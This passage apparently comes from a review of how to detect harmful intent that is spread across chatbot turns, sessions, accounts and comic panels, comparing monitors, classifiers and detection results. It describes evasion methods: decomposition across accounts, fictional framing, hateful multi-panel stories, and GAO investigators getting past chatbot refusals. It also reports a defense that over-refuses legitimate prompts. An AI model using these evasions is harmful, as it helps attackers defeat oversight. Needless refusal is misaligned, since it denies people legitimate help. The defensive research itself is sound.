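The older method may have been right about some chats for the wrong reasons. The predator chats and the ordinary ones came from different sources, so a detector could learn to recognize the source. The predator chats were also more than fifty times as long on average, which gave the detector many more chances to raise a warning.

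### What carries over to chatbots

Vogt and colleagues never let their detector declare a chat safe while messages are still arriving, because a predator could then evade it by starting with a long run of harmless messages. A conversation monitor should keep Daniel's case open for the same reason.

Labeling individual turns should help too. If every turn of a stalker's conversation were labeled "harmful," a detector would learn to flag anyone who writes about a breakup. But relying on a fixed sequence of stages would be risky, because *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* cites research that found three types of predator with different approaches. Users who misuse stories probably vary at least as much.

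The measure of speed needs to change. Grooming does harm through the messages themselves, so every delay allows more harm. In Daniel's story, nothing irreversible happens until the assistant gives out the woman's working days. A warning at the second turn would be no better than one at the sixth, as long as the later one came before that reply, and it would rest on far less evidence. Waiting for 18 messages would not help, though, because the ChatGPT conversations in the collection that Šekrst and Karlić used average only about five turns.

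False alarms can also do less harm with a chatbot, which can withhold one fact and go on helping with the story, whereas a grooming alert may lead to a police investigation. But a company that monitors whole conversations has to read a great deal of private writing. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (2025) explores ways to train grooming detectors without collecting everyone's messages in one place.

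The grooming data has no good equivalent of the honest novelist, who might send the same six turns as a stalker. Its hardest innocent cases are sexual conversations between consenting adults, which share a topic with grooming but have a different purpose.

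## Picture stories with harmless panels and a hateful message

Elvira Bauer was an 18-year-old art student when a Nazi publisher brought out her children's book *Trust No Fox* (1936). According to the German Propaganda Archive at Calvin University, the publisher printed about 100,000 copies, and many schools used the book. Leng and colleagues take their historical example from it, a pair of before-and-after pictures of a Jewish lawyer and his ruined clients. Together the pictures suggest a theft that neither one shows. The clients' purse and basket are full in the first picture and empty in the second, and the calendar on the lawyer's wall has gone from August 13 to June 21.

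In *The Discursive Construction of Antisemitism in Nazi Children's Books*, Green (2023) describes the lawyer as having a hooked nose and thick lips, stock features of antisemitic caricature, even in the first picture. Bauer also printed a rhyme near the pictures that accuses the lawyer outright of taking everything the couple had, so children in 1936 didn't have to work out the message from the pictures alone. To test whether software can infer such a message from pictures alone, Leng and colleagues needed new stories in which each panel looked harmless.

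### Making the stories

Leng and colleagues started with 4,151 public posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, collected over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators independently looked for posts that told a story. A post qualified if it had at least two parts that could become separate pictures and readers had to relate the parts to understand the whole. The annotators asked, for example, whether removing or reordering a part would obscure the meaning. This check comes close to a working test for distributed intent. Both annotators accepted 217 posts, and 64 of those also targeted a social group or a vulnerable population. Leng and colleagues dropped nine that sexualized or sexually exploited minors, which left 55 stories. Of these, 22 are about Black people, 12 about East Asians and nine about Jewish people.

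Leng and colleagues rewrote each story as two to five prompts for an image model, each describing an ordinary scene. In one story, a newsreader introduces a cat as a pet in Europe, and only the last panel turns the broadcast into an insult to Chinese people. They produced every story in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, for a total of 330 versions. They ran each version three times on five image models that keep earlier turns in context, which made 4,950 attempts. If a model refused a panel, they sent the same prompt once more. They counted a story as a failure if any panel was still missing.

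The models completed 4,717 picture sets. Two people labeled each set as hateful or safe, and a third settled disagreements.

| Image model | Failed attempts | Hateful among completed sets | English only | Chinese only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 2.2% | 80.4% | 96.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 5.6% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 4.5% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.1% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 66.1% |
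| GPT Image 2 | 6.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 look safer than the other models only because they write Chinese badly. Many of the stories depend on the text in a sign or speech bubble, and these two models often garbled the characters, so the annotators labeled the result safe. In English, they completed hateful stories about as often as the newer models did.

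The first two annotators agreed on 95.2% of the sets, but about 92% of the sets were hateful, and two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.68, higher than the 0.55 for students judging harm in single prompts. The labels are good evidence that the message is in the pictures, but the annotators had seen examples of the kind of message to look for, so their labels don't show how many ordinary readers would notice it.

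### Harmless counterparts

Leng and colleagues wrote a closely matched harmless version of every hateful story, whereas the grooming data had no such match for its harmful chats. In one hateful story, an armed hunter passes three Black children playing in a forest and makes a dehumanizing remark about them after they have gone. In the harmless version, a park ranger passes the same children in the same forest and remarks that it's a good day for a hike.

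A detector that reacts only to things both versions share, such as Black children in a forest, will flag both equally often, so its recall will equal its false-positive rate. Any gap between the two rates must come from a difference between the versions. Without the counterparts, a detector could score well by flagging every story about a minority, which would seriously harm honest writers.

Ideally, the two stories in a pair would differ only in the hateful message. But in the published example, the ranger carries a hiking staff instead of a rifle, checks a compass instead of lighting a cigarette, and looks friendly. A detector that had only learned to flag rifles and sour faces would classify this pair correctly. A harder test would change only the hunter's last remark, or show the same panels in an order that removes the insult.

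*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used more closely matched pairs, with a harmful caption and a harmless one on the same picture. Across 457 such pairs, the best result was 35% of pairs with both captions judged correctly. In Leng and colleagues' test, the best general model caught about two-thirds of the hateful sets and raised almost no false alarms, so it must have judged about two-thirds of the pairs correctly. The two studies used different models and material, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that the picture stories are easier to tell apart than they should be.

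### What the detectors caught

Leng and colleagues left the two image models that garbled Chinese out of the detection test, because it would be unfair to count an unreadable insult as a detector's miss. They used 969 hateful sets and 990 harmless ones from the other three models. For detectors that accept only one picture at a time, they joined the panels into one tall picture. The other detectors received the panels separately but in order.

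| Detector | Recall, joined | False-positive rate, joined | Recall, separate | False-positive rate, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | – | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 7.3% | 1.0% | – | – |
| Q16 | 34.9% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | – | 25.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.5% | 1.1% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66.7% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.2% |
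| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, describing first | 80.2% | 0.3% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after extra training | – | – | 78.9% | 5.9% |

The first four are dedicated safety tools, and the best of them, Q16, caught about a third of the hateful sets. These tools also miss hate in single pictures. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested moderation tools on AI-generated pictures that people had rated one at a time. Amazon's Rekognition caught 6.8% of those showing hate speech. OpenAI's tool caught 4.3%, counting a flag in any category because it has no specific hate category for pictures. It did no worse on the picture stories, where it caught 7.3%. Leng and colleagues didn't run their detectors on single panels or on single hateful pictures, so their test can't show whether the detectors struggled to combine panels or to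 recognize hate in pictures at all.

General models that read both pictures and text did much better, even though Leng and colleagues tested only small ones. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on a related problem, with 287 unsafe picture sets and 287 safe ones. One unsafe set shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose. GPT-5.4 caught 76% of the unsafe sets but also flagged 6% of the safe ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 86% and flagged 19%, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% and flagged 33%. All three models had helped to check the data, which may have inflated their scores.

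The false alarms in that study came partly from wrongly connecting details. GPT-5.4 inferred an illegal deal from separate pictures of collectibles, cash and handwritten records, when the set showed hobbyists trading. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because a detector has to connect details to find distributed intent, and a thriller contains many that it could connect wrongly. Lv and colleagues trained a small model on explanations of which objects in which pictures belonged together. Its recall rose from 45% to 92%, but the share of safe sets that it flagged also rose, from 4% to 10%.

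Leng and colleagues improved Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite without any training by having it describe the whole picture story and then judge the description. Recall on joined panels rose from 66.7% to 80.2%, and the false-positive rate fell from 3.1% to 0.3%. Because false positives fell, the gain in recall didn't come from simply flagging more stories. Writing the description probably made the model state how the panels were related, which it can skip when it gives a quick verdict. Saha and colleagues found that a similar step helped most smaller models on their captioned pictures, but GPT-5.5 dropped slightly, from 81 to 78 on an F1-based score. The strongest models may already take this step unprompted.

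Extra training on 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recall from 25.9% to 78.9% and its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 5.9%. The training data included other renderings of some test stories. On the 25 stories that did not appear in the training data in any form, recall was 76.7% and the false-positive rate was 7.1%, so most of the improvement carried over to new stories by the same writers.

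### Rereading every prompt

The company that runs an image model can check a story for hateful intent before the pictures are finished. Leng and colleagues placed a monitor between the user and the image model. With each new prompt, the monitor asks Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite whether the whole sequence of prompts so far shows hateful intent. If it does, the monitor blocks the request and ends the session, so the next picture never appears. Rereading the earlier prompts takes little computation, because even for a five-panel story the monitor reads only 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 prompts.

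The researchers needed a separate judge. When they asked one of the image models to judge 100 finished stories itself, it often drew a picture instead of answering, and only 68% of its responses were correct verdicts.

The monitor's recall was 97.3% and its false-positive rate was 1.82%. In this test it read only the prompts, so visual style and image model didn't matter. That left 110 hateful sequences and 110 harmless ones, from 55 stories of each kind in two languages.

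| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful sequences | 107 | 3 |
| Harmless sequences | 2 | 108 |

These counts give a precision of 107/109, or 98.2%. Leng and colleagues' results table lists it as 97.7%. This minor error probably came from copying the F1 or accuracy figure, both of which are 97.7%, into the precision column.

The small sample matters more, because it leaves a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 99% for recall and about 0.5% to 6.4% for the false-positive rate. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the English and Chinese versions of a story as independent, and a model that misclassifies a story in one language may well misclassify it in the other. A separate problem is how a false-positive rate of that size would affect the many honest people who make comics.

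In a second test, the user supplied the first picture and wrote prompts for the rest. The monitor caught 92.6% of 969 hateful stories and flagged none of the 990 harmless ones. Those 990 cases are again variations on 55 stories, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be with 990 unrelated stories.

Leng and colleagues don't report at which turn the monitor raised its warnings. This makes little difference for preventing harm. If the insult comes in the last panel, blocking the last prompt is early enough, and the user is left with a few harmless pictures. But the timing would help explain how the monitor works. Warnings at the last prompt would suggest that it had combined the parts of the story, while warnings at the first would suggest that it had reacted to the rifle. Running the same judge on only the latest prompt would have shown which explanation was right, with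 little extra work.

### Why prompts reveal more than pictures

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite detected 97.3% of the stories when given their prompts, but at most 80.2% when given the finished pictures. Since the same model was used for both, the difference must come from the input.

Part of the reason is that a prompt has to tell the image model what to draw. It identifies the characters, describes their expressions, and gives the exact words in any speech bubble. Someone looking at the finished picture has to work all this out from the image, where some of it may be missing or unclear. A dejected hunter might just look tired, and in small panels the decisive line may be hard to read.

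Models also seem to detect harm better in words than in pictures. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested image-editing systems from Google and OpenAI. The two systems refused 87% and 82% of harmful instructions. When the picture was harmful but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness, they refused only 24% and 22%. Yang and colleagues concede that refusing such an edit isn't always right, since the picture already exists, so some of this gap may reflect policy rather than a failure to detect harm. But OpenAI's system allowed 68% of edits to hateful pictures and 66% of edits to harmless pictures in the same category, which suggests that it hardly detected the hate.

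*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, a 2026 study of ten models that read pictures and text, gives similar evidence. It found that refusals depended mainly on the text, and that harmful pictures alone rarely triggered them. Pictures of harmful writing triggered more refusals, apparently because the models read the words. This would also explain why describing a picture story first helps. The description turns the pictures back into text, although it can't restore what was lost when the story was drawn.

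The second monitor test also fits this explanation. Recall dropped by almost five points when a picture replaced the first prompt. The two tests weighted the stories differently, so the drop is only rough evidence.

A company that runs an image model should therefore check the prompts while it still has them. A social network receives only the finished comic, so it has to rely on the weaker methods.

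### Limits of the test

The researchers wrote all the prompts, including the harmless ones. People who want to spread hate may write less tidily and describe some scenes less fully. The stories also draw on familiar stereotypes. Saha and colleagues warn that a detector can do well on hateful memes by memorizing recurring references, without combining the meaning of the picture and the words. The monitor may have benefited from familiar stereotypes in the same way, so a story built on an unfamiliar slander could be harder to catch.

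Leng and colleagues describe the threat as a user who looks at each result and adapts the next prompt, but the prompts in their experiment did not change in response to the results, so nobody tried to get past the monitor. The 97.3% is therefore the recall against people who don't know that the monitor exists or don't respond to it. Recall would probably be lower against a determined user, but the experiment gives no way to estimate by how much.

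The stories also had at most five panels, so the monitor had very few prompts to keep track of, and almost all of them mattered to the story. A conversation about a novel may run to hundreds of turns, most of them irrelevant to any hidden purpose, so success on five prompts is weak evidence that the monitor would work there.

The biggest difference from Daniel's story is that a hateful comic carries its message whoever asked for it, so a monitor mostly needs to understand the comic's story. The hateful and harmless versions also differ in their wording, whereas a novelist and a stalker could send the same six turns, and a monitor couldn't tell from those turns which of the two had sent them.

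## Detectors that read the whole conversation

The amount of text a detector receives partly determines what it can find. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 methods of attacking chatbots over several turns, distinguishes three *observation scopes*. A turn-level detector receives the latest message or reply and perhaps a little of its context. A session-level detector receives the whole conversation so far. A cross-session detector receives several conversations that somebody has linked, for example because they came from the same account.

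When the user asks about the physiotherapist's working days, a turn-level detector would miss Daniel's grievance. A session-level detector would catch it unless the user had opened a new chat in between, in which case only a cross-session detector could connect the two chats. A cross-session detector can also help to clear people. A user who has spent three months drafting the rest of the novel is much more likely to be a writer, and those drafts may be in other conversations.

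A chat model normally receives the whole conversation but may still judge it badly. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three open-weight models mostly responded safely on the first turn of an attack, but the share of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. The study used only two harmful objectives, but its results suggest that a detector needs a good way to combine evidence from different turns.

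### Combining weak evidence

Suppose one stalker sends a story like Daniel's for every 1,000 writers who do, and a stalker is three times as likely as a writer to send each of the six turns. Under Bayes' rule, each turn triples the odds that the user is a stalker. After one turn the odds are 3 to 1,000, a probability of 0.3%. After six they are 729 to 1,000, or 42%. A detector that judged each turn separately would never get above 0.3% on the same messages.

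Misdirection can undo much of this. If one of the six turns made the user look innocent and divided the odds by three, the final odds would be 81 to 1,000, or 7.5%. Four suspicious turns alone would give the same result, because the misleading turn cancels one of the five suspicious ones.

The ratios are made up, and multiplying them is valid only if the turns are independent given the user's purpose, which they aren't in real conversations. Someone who has given the woman a real home town will probably want a real clinic too, whether he is a stalker or a novelist. If the fifth turn therefore adds no evidence beyond the fourth, the final probability is 20% instead of 42%.

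Dependence can also work in the other direction. The question about working days, for example, is suspicious only after the turns about Daniel. Each turn may therefore have a ratio close to one when a detector scores it separately, and the product then stays close to one, however incriminating the combination is. The correct calculation is

odds after turn t = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₜ

where rᵢ is the probability that a stalker would send turn i after all the earlier turns, divided by the probability that a writer would. A detector has to reread the earlier turns to estimate each ratio.

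Fixed ratios also have the same product in any order, but Li and colleagues found evidence that the order of turns affects an attack's success, beyond any effect of the number of turns.

### Two readings at every turn

No detector can look up these ratios, but a language model can compare the two explanations in words. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a chat model to do so before every reply. The model works through four steps:

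1. It lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, from a fixed set of 11 cues. They include emotional pressure, claims of authority and gradual escalation.
2. It makes the best case for an innocent reading of the user's intent and the best case for a harmful one, and scores each from 1 to 10 for plausibility.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1, for a benign request, to 5, for an overtly harmful one.
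4. It chooses an action based on the risk score. It answers fully at 1 or 2, engages cautiously at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

ARBITER, the guard model that writes out a safe and an unsafe interpretation, does something similar for single prompts. The cautious middle option would suit Daniel's sixth turn well, because the model could finish the scene with an invented timetable.

For training, Miah and colleagues used five automated methods to produce 4,000 attack conversations, and added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. They split each conversation into trajectories, so a six-turn conversation became six examples, each one turn longer than the last. This lets the correct answer change as a conversation develops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference cues, readings, risk score and action for every example. When the reference action was to decline, the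 researchers replaced the original reply with a refusal.

The model first learned to imitate these examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for finding the right cues, giving the right risk score and writing a reply that suited the reference action. The reward for the risk score is asymmetric:

| Error in the risk score | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One too high | −0.2 |
| One too low | −0.4 |
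| Two or more, in either direction | −1 |

This part of the reward penalizes underestimating the risk by one point twice as heavily as overestimating it by one, but the effect is small. If the model is unsure whether a conversation deserves a 2 or a 3, it favors 3 once the probability of a 3 passes 46%, instead of the 50% a symmetric penalty would require. It penalizes larger errors equally in both directions, so declining a harmless request that deserved a 2 gets the same penalty as fully answering a disguised harmful one that deserved a 4.

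Miah and colleagues tested the model on 120 harmful objectives with seven kinds of attack. The average attack success rate was 74.9% without the training and 14.5% with it. With STAIR, a reasoning defense that was the best of the alternatives, the rate was 31.4%. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the TRACE model complied fully 93.3% of the time, about as often as the untrained model, while STAIR complied fully 53.1% of the time. STAIR therefore seems to get some of its safety by refusing legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

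TRACE's lead over STAIR comes almost entirely from the five kinds of attack used in its training. On those, the average success rate was 12.5% against TRACE and 35.2% against STAIR. On the two new kinds, the rates were 20.0% and 19.2% against TRACE, compared with 24.2% and 20.0% against STAIR. The second difference is one objective out of 120. TRACE still did far better than the untrained model on the new attacks, so some of what it learned carries over.

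The cues seem to build up over a conversation. The model flagged at least one on 4% of attack turns at turn 1 and on 85% by turn 7, and it flagged almost none in harmless conversations. Part of the rise may come from which attacks last that long. Some attack methods stop as soon as they succeed, so the conversations that reach turn 7 are disproportionately ones where the model was already resisting.

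For fiction, the main worry is that the cue list includes wrapping a harmful request in fiction or role-play. Whether that cue applies to Daniel's story depends on whether the request is harmful, which is the question the cue is supposed to help answer. A model could easily skip that question and count any dark story as a cue. A novelist who mentions that she has published three thrillers might also set off the cue for claims of authority. Weighing an innocent reading should reduce such mistakes, and the model's scores for the two readings match its actions. But this doesn't show that the scores caused the actions, since a model can also generate reasons to fit a verdict it has already reached.

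The tests on harmless prompts don't settle the matter either, because they use single prompts rather than long stories. Miah and colleagues also trained only small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The results were similar, which suggests that the method isn't specific to one model, but a leading model of late 2026 might gain much less from it.

### A separate classifier

A company can also leave the chat model unchanged and run the conversation through a small classifier that doesn't write out its reasoning. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes one that researchers at the security company Zscaler built.

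The detector has two levels. At the lower level, an encoder, which is a language model that turns text into vectors, processes each turn separately. It produces one vector that summarizes the turn and one for each token in it. At the upper level, a smaller network compares the summaries, taking into account the order of the turns and who wrote each one. This network can also use the token vectors for detail about individual words. It outputs the probability that the conversation is an attack.

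Encoding the turns separately saves a lot of computation. The detector accepts up to 24 turns of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in all. A model that compared every token with every other would make about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. Comparing tokens only within their own turn takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the upper level adds relatively few more.

On a test set of 14,038 conversations, the detector reached an F1 of 0.9394, with a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best rival, had a recall of 78.3% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The published F1 for Opus is 0.8691, but its published precision and recall work out to 0.840, so the detector's lead is larger than the researchers report. The comparison favored the detector because the researchers had trained it, but not Opus, on 98,626 conversations, many from the same collections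 as the test conversations. They did remove duplicates. Zscaler also sells security products, so an independent test would be useful.

Dividing this detector's recall by its false-positive rate gives about 33, so a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by about 33, slightly more than three suspicious turns together do in the example. In the test set, where 41.7% of the conversations were attacks, 96% of flags were correct. If one user in a thousand were a stalker, a flagged user would have about a 3% chance of being one.

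To measure what the upper level contributes, the Zscaler researchers replaced it with a simple average of the turn summaries. Recall fell to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose to 4.6%. An average ignores the order of the turns and how they relate, so about three-quarters of these attacks were recognizable from the content of their turns alone, but the relations between turns matter for many of the rest.

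Showing a model the whole conversation doesn't help much if the model can't put the turns together. Llama 3.3 70B caught 36.2% of the attacks when it received only the last four turns, and 37.0% when it received the whole conversation and took a majority vote on three questions about it. The instructions also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison.

The detector's limits would cause problems with fiction. It keeps only the latest 24 turns, counting the assistant's, so Daniel's grievance would drop out after about a dozen exchanges. It also cuts each turn at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so it would miss most of a chapter that a user pasted in. Its training may also make it more likely to flag stories, because about half of the attack conversations it learned from disguise a request with some kind of framing, including fictional scenarios. The researchers did add harmless conversations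 that resemble attacks, but they describe the resemblance in terms of length, polite follow-up questions and growing complexity, so these examples may not teach the detector to recognize harmless crime fiction.

### When more context hurts

Some detectors get worse when they receive more of the conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) studies GradSafe, a method designed for single prompts. GradSafe adds a short agreeing reply to the user's text and calculates the *gradient*, which is how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how closely its gradient matches that direction. It can do this before the model generates any text.

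Sheta and colleagues applied the method to conversations by scoring groups of consecutive user turns and keeping the highest score. They used 537 attack conversations written by people and 2,000 harmless conversations from real users, matched for length. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation (guessing gives 0.5).

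| User turns scored together | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Scoring one turn at a time worked best on Llama. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless turns dilute the signal because their gradients pull the total away from the harmful direction. In terms of the odds example, the method mixes the evidence when it should multiply it. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because on Qwen the method hardly worked and scoring all the turns together did best.

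The success of single turns also suggests that many of the human-written attacks had at least one turn that looked bad in isolation, which distributed intent does not. Sheta and colleagues tested something closer to distributed intent, using 149 successful attacks from an automated method that builds up context gradually. The AUC was 0.50 for single turns, which is no better than chance, and 0.31 for groups of three, which means the attacks tended to look more innocent than ordinary conversations. One reason may be that the attacker's messages were neutral and polished, while real users are often emotional or bring up sensitive subjects. A gradient-based detector could therefore give an upset novelist a higher risk score than a calm stalker.

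The results depended heavily on the choice of harmless conversations. With 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about subjects like cooking and travel, the AUC for groups of three turns was 0.98. With real conversations it was 0.76. A company that set its threshold to flag 9% of the artificial conversations would have flagged 91% of the real ones. Length explains some of this, because most of the artificial conversations had only two turns, and a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high score. A few of the real conversations also contained attack templates or role-play that tested the model's safety.

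More context helps when the detector is a language model that can reason about what it reads. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on simulated tasks in which a user split a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests to an AI agent. One monitor rated the agent's current action, first with only the current message and then with the full history. The full history raised its recall from 78% to 94% at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. A second monitor, which used the full history to judge the combined intent of all the tasks, reached 96% recall. Its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the monitor that received single messages.

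The monitor that judged combined intent usually flagged too early. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the whole goal. Only 17% of this monitor's first flags met that standard, compared with 43% for the monitor that rated actions using the full history. No monitor they highlight did better than 50%. Many early flags fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

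The 17% is partly a result of the standard used. The monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent committed to anything, and if those flags are counted, its result is close to that of the monitor that rated actions. In Daniel's story, such a flag would fall on the question about working days and still come in time.

A monitor that works well on short conversations may not work well on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on conversations between AI agents and their tools that ran from 2 to 64 turns. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short conversations did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short conversations predicted this. Since a novelist's conversation can run to hundreds of turns, a company should test its monitor at that length before relying on it.

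### Cost and delay

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every turn does much more work as the conversation grows. Over a 200-turn conversation, it reads 200 × 201/2 = 20,100 turns, about 100 times as many as a monitor that reads each turn once. The Zscaler design could avoid most of this work because it encodes each turn separately, so a company could store the vectors and rerun only the small upper network.

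Users notice the delay from written reasoning, because the model has to finish it before starting the reply. TRACE writes an average of 251 tokens of reasoning per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 during attacks, while STAIR writes 594 in ordinary conversations and 660 during attacks. TRACE's pattern is better because almost all users are harmless, and it gives them the shortest wait.

A separate monitor requires running another model, but the company doesn't have to retrain its assistant. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that reads the ongoing conversation and gives the assistant written feedback before it answers. Giving feedback is more flexible than blocking the message. For example, the feedback on Daniel's sixth turn could be to write the scene without the real timetable.

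Another way to save time is to let a warning take effect one turn later. *THRD* (2026), a defense that needs no training, infers the user's cumulative intent from the ordered history and also assesses the assistant's replies. A worrying reply raises the risk score for the next turn, so the system doesn't have to hold back every reply until a filter has checked it. This works if an attacker needs several more answers, but it would fail on Daniel's story if the sixth reply gave the woman's working days, because the user would have what he wanted by the seventh turn.

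### Linking sessions

The monitor for picture stories works only if the company keeps the full session. Cross-session detection requires keeping much more data, but it can greatly improve recall. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared detectors on 336 scenarios, some of which spread a harmful task over separate sessions. A detector that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6%, while their own system, which combines sessions from the same user, reached 75.0%. Precision was about 95% for both.

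Magnet keeps a checklist for each user. Experts first list the capabilities each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model marks those the assistant's replies have supplied. The marks accumulate, so any number of harmless sessions in between can't dilute them, and the system flags a user who has enough of the items for one attack. A simpler detector that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions reached 72.0% recall, so most of the improvement seems to come from linking the sessions and not from the checklist.

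Isak and Dressman ignore the user's stated purpose because people can lie about it. That makes the checklist hard to fool with a false explanation, but it also removes information that might distinguish a novelist from a stalker. If the list for stalking included a named person's workplace and working hours, both would match the same items. The system also can't detect an attack that the experts didn't foresee.

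Magnet assumes that each person uses one account. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a hard limit on what a monitor can detect when someone uses several. Three accounts might each ask for a different harmless-looking piece of a task. They could belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the answers elsewhere. The company's records would be the same either way, so any rule based on those records must treat both cases alike, however intelligent the monitor is.

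Suppose that an attacker needs several pieces, that honest users make at least d requests for each piece, and that the monitor can't distinguish their requests from the attacker's. If the monitor blocks an average of B honest requests, the attacker still succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − B/d. When d is 200 and B is 2, the attack succeeds at least 99% of the time. The monitor does better if honest users keep recognizable accounts and attackers use new ones, because a new account is then a clue. Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from what the monitor blocks.

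They also tested ten defenses on 91 tasks, together with 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. None stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of the innocent requests. The tasks were synthetic and concerned computer security, and the experiments can't show how often anyone attacks a real service this way, but the proof doesn't depend on the tasks. To get past the limit it establishes, a company needs another source of evidence or control, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts. These make the service less private and harder for honest people to use.

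A monitor could try to link accounts by what they ask about. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes one that retrieves similar requests from other accounts and judges them together. It updates its existing groups as requests come in. Regrouping all the stored requests each time would be too slow, because doubling their number quadruples the computation. Relying on similarity is risky for fiction because many unrelated people write about stalkers. A monitor that grouped them could combine the motive from one person's novel with the target from another's.

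These detectors depend on keeping people's conversations, and customers have objected. Anthropic requires safeguards for its most capable models that work over a retained window of usage because, it says, some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the company at first required data to be kept for 30 days, which led businesses such as Microsoft to restrict their own use of the models. It dropped the requirement less than three months later. OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and replies.

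If the text isn't retained, it is less likely to leak or be read by employees, but software still has to process it. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor as a form of surveillance, which for a novelist could cover months of unpublished drafts. That surveillance is easier to justify for tasks that people can split among many sessions, such as building a cyberattack, than for a case like Daniel's, where one session already contains the motive, the name and the clinic.

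## Judging the reply instead of the user's purpose

Conversation monitors collect evidence about the user's purpose, but the user writes most of that evidence. A stalker can call himself a novelist, add a cheerful chapter or leave out his motive. Another approach is to set purpose aside as far as possible and judge what the reply would let somebody do if they used it outside the story.

Judging the reply has practical advantages. The company has the whole reply before the user receives it, so the user can't lie about what it contains. Because a novelist and a stalker get the same answer, nobody has to accuse the novelist, and the company doesn't need to store months of her drafts. This approach would also have cleared the hacker story that Zhao and colleagues' system refused because of its hero's plans.

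### The Accountability Office test

The argument gained support in November 2026, when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*. That spring, GAO investigators had covertly tested the four most used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They tested two, chosen at random, on a bombing that would kill many people, and the other two on an attack on the power grid that would damage the economy.

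All four chatbots produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards were triggered at some point, refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them each time with what GAO calls common techniques. GAO didn't publish those techniques or reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

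Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the safeguards depend on a signal the attacker writes. The investigators' prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms, but the investigators succeeded once they adapted their questions to the answers. If the refusals had depended only on what an answer would enable, asking for the same information differently shouldn't have made much difference.

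GAO's test doesn't show that judging replies would have worked better. GAO didn't compare safeguards, and without knowing its methods, readers can't tell whether the investigators lied about their purpose, split the task into pieces or did something else. OpenAI had also started training its models to judge their own replies in August 2025, beginning with GPT-5, so ChatGPT probably had some version of that safeguard when GAO tested it.

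GAO checked the plans with outside experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the suggested locations, but it couldn't verify every step. GAO calls a plan viable if somebody could probably carry it out using what the chatbot supplied, which doesn't guarantee the attack would succeed. GAO also tested each platform with only one scenario, so the results don't show how often such attempts work or which chatbot is safest.

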